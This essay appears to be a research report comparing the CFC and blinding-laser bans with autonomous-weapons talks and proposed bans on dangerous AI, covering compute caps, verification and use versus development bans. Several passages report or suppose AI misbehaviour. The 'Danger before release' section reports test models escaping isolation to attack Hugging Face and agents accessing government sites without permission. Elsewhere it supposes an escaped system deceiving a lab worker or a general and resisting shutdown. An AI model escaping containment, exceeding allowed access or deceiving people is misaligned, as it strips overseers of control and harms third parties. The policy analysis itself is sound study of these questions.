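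All this was easier because the United States, the largest producer, wanted the ban out of self-interest. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites an official American estimate from 1988 that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it benefits worth trillions, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The estimated benefits to Americans exceeded a trillion dollars even if no other country acted.

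### The fall in CFCs and the state of the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol probably has the best compliance record of any ban on a widely used technology. Every country has ratified it, and the Ozone Secretariat says the parties have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

The harm is falling much more slowly, because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. The treaty's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. American government researchers now expect the Antarctic hole to recover by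 the 2070s (The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026)). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year (NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026)).

The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, according to SciTechDaily's *This Year’s Antarctic Ozone Hole Was Shockingly Small* (2025), and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. Wind caused most of the difference. Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles (roughly 10% to 20%) larger with the chlorine levels of 2000.

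Manufacturers first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which destroy less ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which destroy none but are powerful greenhouse gases. The protocol's members restricted HFCs in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, and worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) estimates that this will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. If the protocol had not allowed members to add chemicals, it would have protected the ozone layer partly through substitutes that warm the planet.

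The protocol also exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that relying on this assumption no longer protects the ozone layer. A plant that handles 100,000 tonnes a year would release 500 tonnes at a leak rate of 0.5%, but 3,000 tonnes at 3%. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that such emissions, together with debris from spacecraft, could delay the ozone layer's recovery by up to a decade.

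### The illegal CFC-11

The most serious known violation of the protocol involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that somebody was probably still making it.

Montzka and colleagues had compared how much CFC-11 was in the air from year to year. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys roughly 100,000 tonnes annually, so if the total in the atmosphere falls by only 40,000 tonnes, new emissions must have offset about 60,000 tonnes of the loss. Old foam and refrigerators still leak CFC-11, but those emissions should shrink over time. Instead, the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or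 25%.

The team considered innocent explanations, such as faster demolition of old buildings, but none could plausibly explain so large a rise. The gap between northern and southern concentrations had also widened, which pointed to a source in the northern hemisphere. Other industrial gases reached a Hawaiian observatory at the same times as the CFC, which suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

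Within weeks, EIA investigators contacted Chinese foam makers and published what they had heard. Eighteen companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and worked well.

In a second *Nature* paper, published in 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the source to eastern China. They used readings from air stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which spiked when air arrived from certain directions. By running weather models backwards, they estimated where that air had picked up the gas. They found that eastern China emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global rise.

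Chinese authorities inspected foam makers and reported closing illegal production sites. Global CFC-11 emissions then fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their 2008–12 level, and stations near China recorded a large drop there. The lasting damage to the ozone layer appears small because the violation ended fairly quickly, though foam from those years will leak CFC-11 for decades.

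Atmospheric measurements exposed the rise in CFC emissions, which government reports would never have done. The scientists needed no permission from China and no inspectors there. But they took about six years to detect the rise, and they could trace part of it to China only because two stations happened to be downwind. No one has fully located the rest, because large parts of the world have no station close enough.

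This blind spot remains. At their November 2026 meeting, members of the protocol discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but couldn't agree on how host countries would run them. They also asked for more analysis and voluntary data sharing to help explain a gap between reported and measured emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports the WMO's warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing.

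### Autonomous weapons already in use

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone switches it on. International law has no agreed definition, according to Longterm Wiki, but most proposals use one close to this. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟*, an explainer in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, contrasts such a weapon with an armed drone that flies itself to the battlefield but waits for an operator to choose a target and order the strike. The person who launches an autonomous weapon may know what kind of target it will attack, but not whom it will hit or when.

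Some weapons that fit the definition are decades old. Since around 1980, warships have carried guns that can automatically shoot down incoming missiles, and Israel's Harpy, from the 1990s, circles an area and dives into any enemy radar it detects. Human Rights Watch (2024), which campaigns for a treaty, points out that such systems were limited in what types of target they could attack, where they operated and for how long. A missile is also much easier to recognise than a combatant, who may be surrendering.

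In Ukraine, some drones use AI to steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that an operator has marked, so that they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link. It would be a fairly small technical step to let a drone that can already recognise a tank choose its own targets.

Sources disagree about how often armies have taken that step. Activists say drones that can strike independently have been deployed in a few cases but not widely, the Associated Press reported in WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. According to KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), humans remain remotely in control for now, even in Sudan, where the UN attributes 80% of civilian deaths this year to drones. UN investigators reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made drone may have attacked retreating fighters in Libya on its own, but they didn't establish that it had. Accounts differ partly because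 it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a person approved a strike.

### The talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as booby traps. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. In 2019 they endorsed principles under which existing law applies to all weapons and humans stay responsible for their use. At a review conference in 2021, they couldn't agree to start work on a treaty on autonomous weapons. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who speaks for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, told Fortune (2021) it was "a complete failure".

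Supporters of a treaty then took the issue to the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority vote. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold meetings on the subject, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). The vote showed how isolated the opponents were, but such resolutions couldn't oblige any state to give up a weapon. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved another resolution in October 2026, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) described as a call by 163 states to negotiate (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026)).

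The next review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Reuters figures in Al Bayan. The ICRC wanted to ban weapons with unpredictable effects and those that target people directly. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed a reliable way to switch them off and limits on the types of target, where the weapons operate and for how long.

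The United States, Russia and Israel argued that existing humanitarian law was enough. The United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines. In 2021, its delegation had said a non-binding text would help clarify what the law already requires, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Russia has traditionally refused to commit itself in advance. This time it objected to the agenda on the first day, and procedural disputes led to the cancellation of some formal sessions.

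The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. Government experts have 2027 and 2028 to write a text and will then recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference said that reaching this point had taken more than ten years of discussion, Anews reports. Some delegations had refused the word "negotiate", so the compromise uses a weaker verb, which Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* gives as "develop".

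Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both descriptions seem fair. The experts will finally be drafting rules, but the countries most opposed to binding ones kept their veto and gave up only the time the talks will take.

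Treaty supporters could negotiate among themselves outside the convention. Other governments did this with anti-personnel landmines, which more than 160 countries have banned under a 1997 treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but the treaty made mines less acceptable even to some armies outside it. It is now in doubt because Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave it to defend themselves against Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty without the major military powers could also lose members if they felt threatened.

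### The 1995 ban on blinding lasers

Countries can still reach agreement under the consensus rule. In October 1995 the same convention banned laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company was already offering one for export, and the US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser.

Sweden and the ICRC had been pressing for a ban on blinding lasers for years when Human Rights Watch publicised the American programmes in 1995. Doctors and veterans' groups found the idea of deliberately blinding soldiers repellent. The Pentagon at first opposed a ban but reversed its position that September, and the army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards.

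The ban on blinding lasers was narrow enough for armies to accept. It forbids the use and transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind, but not research on them. Armies kept the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs, even though these can blind someone by accident. They also kept dazzlers, which impair sight temporarily, and had plenty of other weapons for disabling enemy soldiers.

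Blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon of war in the three decades since they were banned. The ban probably helped, but armies might have lost interest anyway, since smoke and protective goggles offer some defence. No country had yet built its tactics around the weapon or had a large industry selling it, so countries had little to lose by giving it up.

### Inspecting a gas, a laser and a program

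A CFC molecule is the same whoever made it, and it stays in the air long enough for scientists in other countries to detect it. Inspectors would need to get much closer to a laser weapon, but they could learn a lot from its beam, power and optics. They might still disagree with the owner of a dual-purpose device about whether it was specifically designed to blind.

An autonomous drone and a remote-controlled one can have the same camera, processor, motor and warhead. Suppose an inspector confirms on Monday that each of 1,000 drones waits for an operator's approval before firing. On Tuesday the army can install software that skips this step without changing how the drones look. To detect the change, the inspector would have to see the software the army loads before each mission. Armies are unlikely to allow this because an enemy could use the same information to defeat the weapon.

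Reading the code might not settle the matter either. A neural network that recognises vehicles consists of millions of numbers, and an inspector can't reliably tell from them what the weapon will attack in unfamiliar conditions. Testing helps, but it can't cover every battlefield. It is also unclear what counts as human control. The log would show a human decision for every target even if an operator approved 200 an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each.

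Crashed drones provide some evidence. Soldiers recover them, and engineers can examine their chips and sometimes their software. A drone with no radio receiver or control cable can't receive orders after launch. Such discoveries could expose a large programme, but only after the weapons were in use. Proposals for verifying bans meant to prevent an AI catastrophe face the same difficulty with software, though large training runs need conspicuous hardware.

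### Why the CFC ban was easier

The three technologies differ on nearly everything that affects whether governments can ban them.

| | CFCs | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread when governments acted | In everyday use worldwide | Prototypes and early exports | Older defensive systems in service, newer drones in limited use |
| Military value | Low, apart from a few specialised uses | Low | High, especially where jamming cuts radio links |
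| Substitutes | Ready for sprays, developed within years for most other uses | Many other weapons | Remote control, which needs a working link and more operators |
| Producers | A small number of chemical companies | A few countries | Many countries and companies, and potentially armed groups |
| Detecting a violation | Air samples, even from abroad | Mostly by examining the device | Very hard without access to the software |

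CFCs were in far wider use when governments banned them than autonomous weapons are now, so wide use alone can't explain why the weapons talks have stalled. The important difference is that complying while others cheat is more dangerous with weapons. Americans would have had less skin cancer even if the United States had given up CFCs alone, but an army that gives up autonomous weapons alone may lose a battle to one that keeps them. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Countries Take Small Steps Toward Limiting Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, David van Weel, then a NATO official, made this argument about an attack by a swarm of drones, saying that defenders would need AI to counter AI.

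Weak verification makes this fear worse. Governments might give up some military advantage if they were confident that rivals had done the same. They could tolerate a few years of undetected cheating on CFCs because an extra 13,000 tonnes a year delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but a few years of undetected work on autonomous weapons could decide a war.

The number of potential producers also limits what a treaty could do. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, told KPBS that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build autonomous weapons. Trade restrictions worked against CFCs because refrigerator makers needed a chemical that came from a few large plants. Drone makers can use ordinary cameras, processors and open-source software, and no country could cut off all of these without damaging its own economy.

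A narrower ban, covering only autonomous weapons that target people, would have better prospects. Armies need these weapons less than ones that shoot down missiles or keep attacking tanks when their radios fail. The ban would therefore leave armies the uses they value most, much as the 1995 protocol left them laser range-finders. Compliance would still be hard to verify, because a software update could switch a drone from recognising tanks to recognising soldiers. But governments might accept that risk more readily if breaking the rule brought little military advantage.

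## Bans proposed to prevent an AI catastrophe

Campaigners want governments to ban autonomous weapons and several other dangerous kinds of AI before a disaster happens. Some proposals would forbid uses that could kill enormous numbers of people, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or help design a pathogen. Others would forbid building the most capable systems at all, because supporters of these bans doubt that anyone could control them.

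### Bans on catastrophic uses

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is a political statement with no inspections or penalties, so each government polices itself. It will probably hold for now, because a leader who let software launch missiles would give up much power and gain little.

Deciding what counts as human control is harder. Suppose software alerts a president to incoming missiles, estimates their number, and ranks the possible responses, with ten minutes left to choose. A human makes the decision but bases it almost entirely on the software's output. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because the system was new and he didn't trust it. An officer who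 had come to trust a more reliable system might have believed its false alarm.

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975, but it has no inspectors and no specific rule about AI systems that help someone make such weapons. For now, preventing such help is mostly up to developers, who filter their models' answers and train the models to refuse these requests. Users of open-weight models can remove those refusals, as people already do with image models.

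The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which campaigners launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, would cover both dangers in one international agreement. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reports that the first signatories included ten Nobel laureates and senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none of those companies' chief executives. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives examples of red lines without endorsing a particular list. Several concern uses, such as nuclear launch, mass surveillance, and killing without meaningful human control. Others concern a system's abilities, such as copying or improving itself without permission, or continuing to run when people try to shut it down. Some of these would forbid developing such a system as well as deploying it, so the Global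 Call is partly a development ban.

The campaigners imagine a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to check compliance. They wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but with a few weeks left, governments have not done so. In September, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, backed red lines and independent verification (Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026)). Later that month, President Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme" in a speech to the General Assembly (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026)). In late November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, gave governments another year to agree on safeguards (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish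 AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)).

### Bans on development

Most proposed development bans target superintelligence, AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. More than 71,000 people have signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 petition for a ban. The signatories include Prince Harry, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the former national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

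A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). MIRI is a non-profit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in Congress. On 12 November four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division to halt further development.

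| Proposal | What it would forbid | Enforcer | When the ban would end | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Unspecified | When scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Petition |
| MIRI draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations, and research that leads towards superintelligence | A council led by the United States and China, with inspectors | When the danger has passed, possibly after decades | Draft without government backing |
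| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence, and for now any work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | The pause ends once the department has staff and safety rules; the superintelligence ban is permanent | In committee |
| Non-profits' lawsuit | Building or deploying anything more capable than the five companies' current best models | A California court | When the companies prove the technology is under human control | Awaiting a ruling |

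Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban artificial superintelligence has the toughest penalties. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and a court could dissolve a company that broke the rules, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that companies could not even fine-tune the systems the bill covers during the pause. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats have since won both chambers, but the bill lapses when the current Congress ends in January. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and Trump could veto it.

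The lawsuit relies on existing law. The non-profits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, in breach of California's law against unfair competition (Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). But a judge who agreed would have to define "more capable", and developers measure capability with dozens of tests that can give conflicting results. The order would also leave companies outside the lawsuit, including all the Chinese ones, free to continue. Phil Aroneanu, who runs one of the non-profits, accepts that a real pause needs government inspections and clear consequences for violations, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*.

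State governments have asked courts for narrower orders. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida wants a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want to bar the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values.

### How a computing limit would work

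A limit on computing power gives inspectors a quantity to measure. Training a model takes an enormous number of simple arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations (FLOP), and more of them generally produce a more capable model. The largest training runs need many thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and which use enough electricity to be noticeable.

MIRI's proposed treaty would let anyone train a model with fewer than 10²² operations, require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴, and ban anything larger. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so it would have been over the limit. People could keep using it and other existing models, but no company could train another on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

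To check compliance, governments would first have to find existing chips, using sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and spies. They would then track new ones from the factory. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is optimistic, together they would take about a week to reach 10²² operations, the level at which training requires approval, and about two years to reach 10²⁴, the level at which it is banned. A small group could therefore secretly train a model without the required approval, but would need years to reach the banned level.

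Inspectors inside the monitored buildings would check whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. At first they would need regular physical access. Scher and colleagues hope tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips could later replace many of these visits, but the technology is at an early stage.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 4 × 10²³ in five years, well under the limit. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into more efficient AI, and inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues note that at most tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Even so, this is probably the weakest part of the plan, because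 a researcher can work out a new algorithm without using many chips, and an interviewer can't easily tell that someone is hiding it.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a similar moratorium, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. MIRI's version, by Scher and colleagues, is more explicit about the politics. They estimate that the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another competitor would catch up in perhaps two years if both countries stopped without an agreement binding other countries. They therefore propose using export controls and sanctions to pressure countries that refuse to join, and then disrupting those countries' projects by other means, presumably including sabotage or force.

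The plan's supporters concede that it would give up useful inventions, surrender the American lead and hand governments surveillance powers that they could abuse. It would also leave existing chips in place, so a country that quit the treaty could quickly start a large training run.

### Danger before release

People who want development bans think use bans act too late. A company usually has a new model for weeks or months before it sells access, while staff test it and may use it for their own work. During that time, someone could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could do something its developers didn't intend. The EU's list of prohibited practices mostly doesn't cover this period, because research and testing are exempt before a system reaches the market.

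During this period, in July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing in a supposedly isolated environment reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, arguing that it was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar escapes during testing.

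OpenAI acknowledges that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). In September, it paused training of its most advanced models after revealing that AI agents had, among other things, accessed government websites without permission (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). No law required the pause, and OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to resume training.

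A model can also be dangerous before release without escaping. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had tested unreleased models and found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first and are keeping their methods secret. A ban on using AI to break encryption would have done little good, because it would not have covered the tests if it exempted research, and would have stopped the companies from warning anyone if it didn't.

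This example doesn't clearly favour a development ban either. The weaknesses already existed in the mathematics, and both companies argue that adversaries would eventually have found them even if legitimate researchers had slowed down. A company that wanted to fix the problem found it early, which probably made the world safer. But that safety depended on two companies keeping a secret and behaving well, and a less careful developer with the same model could have done great damage before releasing anything.

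Scher and colleagues add a practical reason to act before training. Once a dangerous model exists, enforcing a ban on its use requires controlling every computer that could run it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. A trained model is also quick to copy, so a single leak could make the ban unenforceable.

### What use bans can still prevent

A use ban can prevent a particular disaster without making the model safe. If no country connects AI to its launch systems, a model can't fire missiles directly, however badly it behaves. To make a biological weapon, someone has to obtain materials and do laboratory work. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus, and a law can require them to check every order, whether or not AI helped design it.

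Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next decade is 5%, with 2 percentage points from biological attacks, 1 from nuclear accidents and 2 from loss of control. If bans on certain uses of AI halved the biological and nuclear risks, the total would fall to 3.5%. That would be a large benefit, though most of the risk would remain.

The estimate assumes that the risks are separate, but a system that had escaped human control might look for another route if one were blocked, perhaps by deceiving a laboratory worker or a general. Use bans are therefore much better protection against criminals and careless officials than against a superintelligence. How useful they are depends largely on which danger comes first.

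### A hypothetical ban on unsupervised AI research

A law could forbid AI systems to conduct AI research unsupervised and require a qualified person to approve each experiment. The rule would be meant to keep AI from improving itself faster than people could follow. This law is hypothetical, but the November lawsuit also asks the court to stop AI from autonomously directing AI research, according to Nagle's *Just the Docs*. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, by Chinese and Western scientists, proposes a red line on AI that improves itself without human approval.

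The leading developers are the obvious companies to regulate, since they are also the main users of AI for AI research. A regulator could require them to record every experiment and who approved it, but approval could easily become a formality. If a company ran 3,000 experiments a day and had ten supervisors, each would have about 96 seconds per experiment over an eight-hour shift. The regulator could instead limit each supervisor to 20 approvals a day, which would require 150 supervisors. That limit would be easier to check and would also slow the research.

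Distributors would be less help. Cloud companies know who rents their chips and for how long, and could report unusually large customers. But they can't easily tell what the chips are being used for, because an AI agent that rewrites training software looks much like one doing any other programming. A developer with its own data centre also wouldn't need to rent from them.

The law would have to apply to users such as academics, start-ups and hobbyists, some of whom run open-weight models on their own machines. Police would rarely learn of a violation unless a colleague reported it. Most of their experiments would be too small to matter, but an efficient new training method found on a small computer might also work on a large one.

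Data centres are easy to find, and inspectors could check that a company had reported all its large training runs, but they couldn't tell from the chips whether a person or an AI had thought of an experiment run on them.

The best version of the ban would probably combine makers' records with inspections of their data centres. Even then, a company could comply fully while its supervisors approved experiments they didn't understand, so the ban might do little to reduce the danger.

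### Whether anyone has stopped a technology this valuable

Critics often object that development bans have no precedent, because nobody has stopped a technology that was both profitable and useful in war. Several researchers have looked for counterexamples. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected cases of technological restraint and argued that people underestimate how common it is, because abandoned technologies are easier to forget than successful ones. Sweden, for example, spent years working towards an atomic bomb and then gave it up.

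Jeffrey Heninger and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, looked for "resisted technological temptations", meaning technologies that people held back from despite strong incentives. They studied nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate), and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines quickly. Their cases mostly involve caution, regulation and public disapproval, and few involve an outright ban.

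Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, gave a longer list in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). It includes human cloning and the genetic modification of people, which most countries have hardly pursued even without a treaty. She also disputed the idea that countries must race to build advanced AI, arguing that even a selfish government should prefer not to race if the winner is likely to die along with everyone else.

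Her argument depends heavily on how high governments think the risk is. Suppose a government values beating its rival at 10 points, losing to it at −10 and human extinction at −100. If building superintelligence has a 10% chance of killing everyone, building it after the rival has stopped is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. Stopping is worth 0, so the government should stop too. If the rival keeps building, stopping is worth 0.9 × (−10) − 0.1 × 100 = −19, while racing with an even chance of winning is worth −10, so the government should build. Each government would stop if it was sure the other had, so verification matters a great deal. But if both thought the risk was only 1%, building alone would be worth 8.9, and they would build even with perfect verification.

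Most of the historical examples don't meet the critics' standard. Cloning has little military value, and nobody had a large geoengineering business to lose. Nuclear power was commercially valuable, but some countries restricted and slowed it while others kept building. Far fewer countries have acquired nuclear weapons than could have made them, but the countries that already had them built tens of thousands. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it could rely on its nuclear arsenal. The Soviet Union signed the international ban on them but secretly ran an enormous programme.

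The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shows that rivals can hold back a useful military technology when they can watch each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their defences against ballistic missiles very limited, and each could check the other by satellite. The limits lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew. The treaty is only a partial precedent for AI, because missile defence had no consumer market.

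The critics seem right that a permanent ban on something as valuable as advanced AI has no close precedent. But very few technologies are comparable, so the lack of a precedent is only moderate evidence that such a ban would fail. There are better precedents for delay, and a ten-year delay might be very useful if researchers spent it learning to control these systems.

### Testing the CFC counterexample

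CFCs are the best apparent exception. They were profitable, and armed forces used them, for example to clean electronics, but governments ended nearly all production within a few decades. This disproves the simplest version of the objection, that an established industry can always defeat a ban.

The ban on CFCs doesn't show that governments could ban advanced AI. People who bought refrigerators didn't care which chemical cooled their food, so chemical companies could sell them a replacement. CFCs also made up only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. AI companies' customers, however, pay for the same abilities that make a model dangerous. A specialised system might do some of the same work, such as finding new drugs, but it would not replace a model that can do almost any job.

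The AI industry also has far more to lose. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company's best models are a major part of its business.

The fear of falling behind a rival, a major concern with weapons, was mostly absent from the CFC talks. A ban on advanced AI would be more like the CFC ban if governments came to believe that a superintelligence would threaten its own builders. Each country would then benefit from stopping even if others didn't, though it would still be exposed to whatever they built.

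### Resilience instead of bans

Some researchers would rather prepare society for advanced AI than try to prevent it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI will transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They want governments to reform institutions, and they consider societal resilience the most neglected defence.

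OpenAI's leaders make a similar argument by comparing AI to cars. They say governments made driving safer with better roads, seat belts and traffic laws, and didn't have to stop people from driving. OpenAI sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in this conclusion.

Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, cost much less than defending against them. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may have the advantage for a while. The cryptographic weaknesses are evidence for both sides. A safer replacement already exists, and OpenAI and Anthropic are hurrying to move their systems to it by the first half of 2027. But they had expected this to take several more years, and many smaller organisations will be slower.

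A large advantage of resilience over a ban is that it also helps against countries and criminals who ignore the rules. Vaccines and secure hospital computers are useful whoever launches the attack. Resilience offers much less protection against a system that can defeat every defence at once, so the disagreement is partly about whether such a system is likely. Governments could pursue both approaches, though the two would compete for money and attention.

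### Public support

Americans are worried enough about AI that some kind of ban is politically plausible. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

The forum thread *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes figures from a 2025 poll that asked more directly about development. In that poll, 64% thought companies should not build superhuman AI until it was proved safe, and only 5% liked the current approach. Transformer reported that 30% of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI.

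People didn't have to give anything up to answer this way, and voters might feel differently about a ban that lowered the value of their pensions or seemed to help China. The votes against data centres in November 2026 are a more serious sign of opposition to the industry, since about 33 of roughly 45 local measures passed with restrictions. But Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. They might therefore accept a dangerous model if it were trained in another state.

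### Whether narrow bans lead to wider ones

Supporters of narrow bans hope that governments will learn from them and then attempt something larger. The Montreal Protocol began with modest cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals and became a near-total ban on them. MIRI's researchers also propose reaching their treaty in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building, because they know governments won't accept the full treaty now.

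A narrow ban can also satisfy the public and leave the main danger in place. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. Fallout had frightened people, and protests faded once the tests moved underground. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it. A complete ban did not open for signature until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

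The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout and may have made later arms control easier, so its supporters had reason to accept it. But the parties banned only the tests they could detect without inspecting each other's territory, which left the hardest part of a full ban unsolved. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, gave its members the reporting rules, expert panels and way to tighten the limits that they needed for the larger ban.

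There is little sign so far that narrow AI bans are reducing support for wider ones. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed both the Global Call and the Statement on Superintelligence. Politicians are less likely to support both kinds of ban. A senator who has voted for a popular ban on deepfakes can tell worried voters that Congress has acted on AI, and AI companies may accept only a narrow rule.

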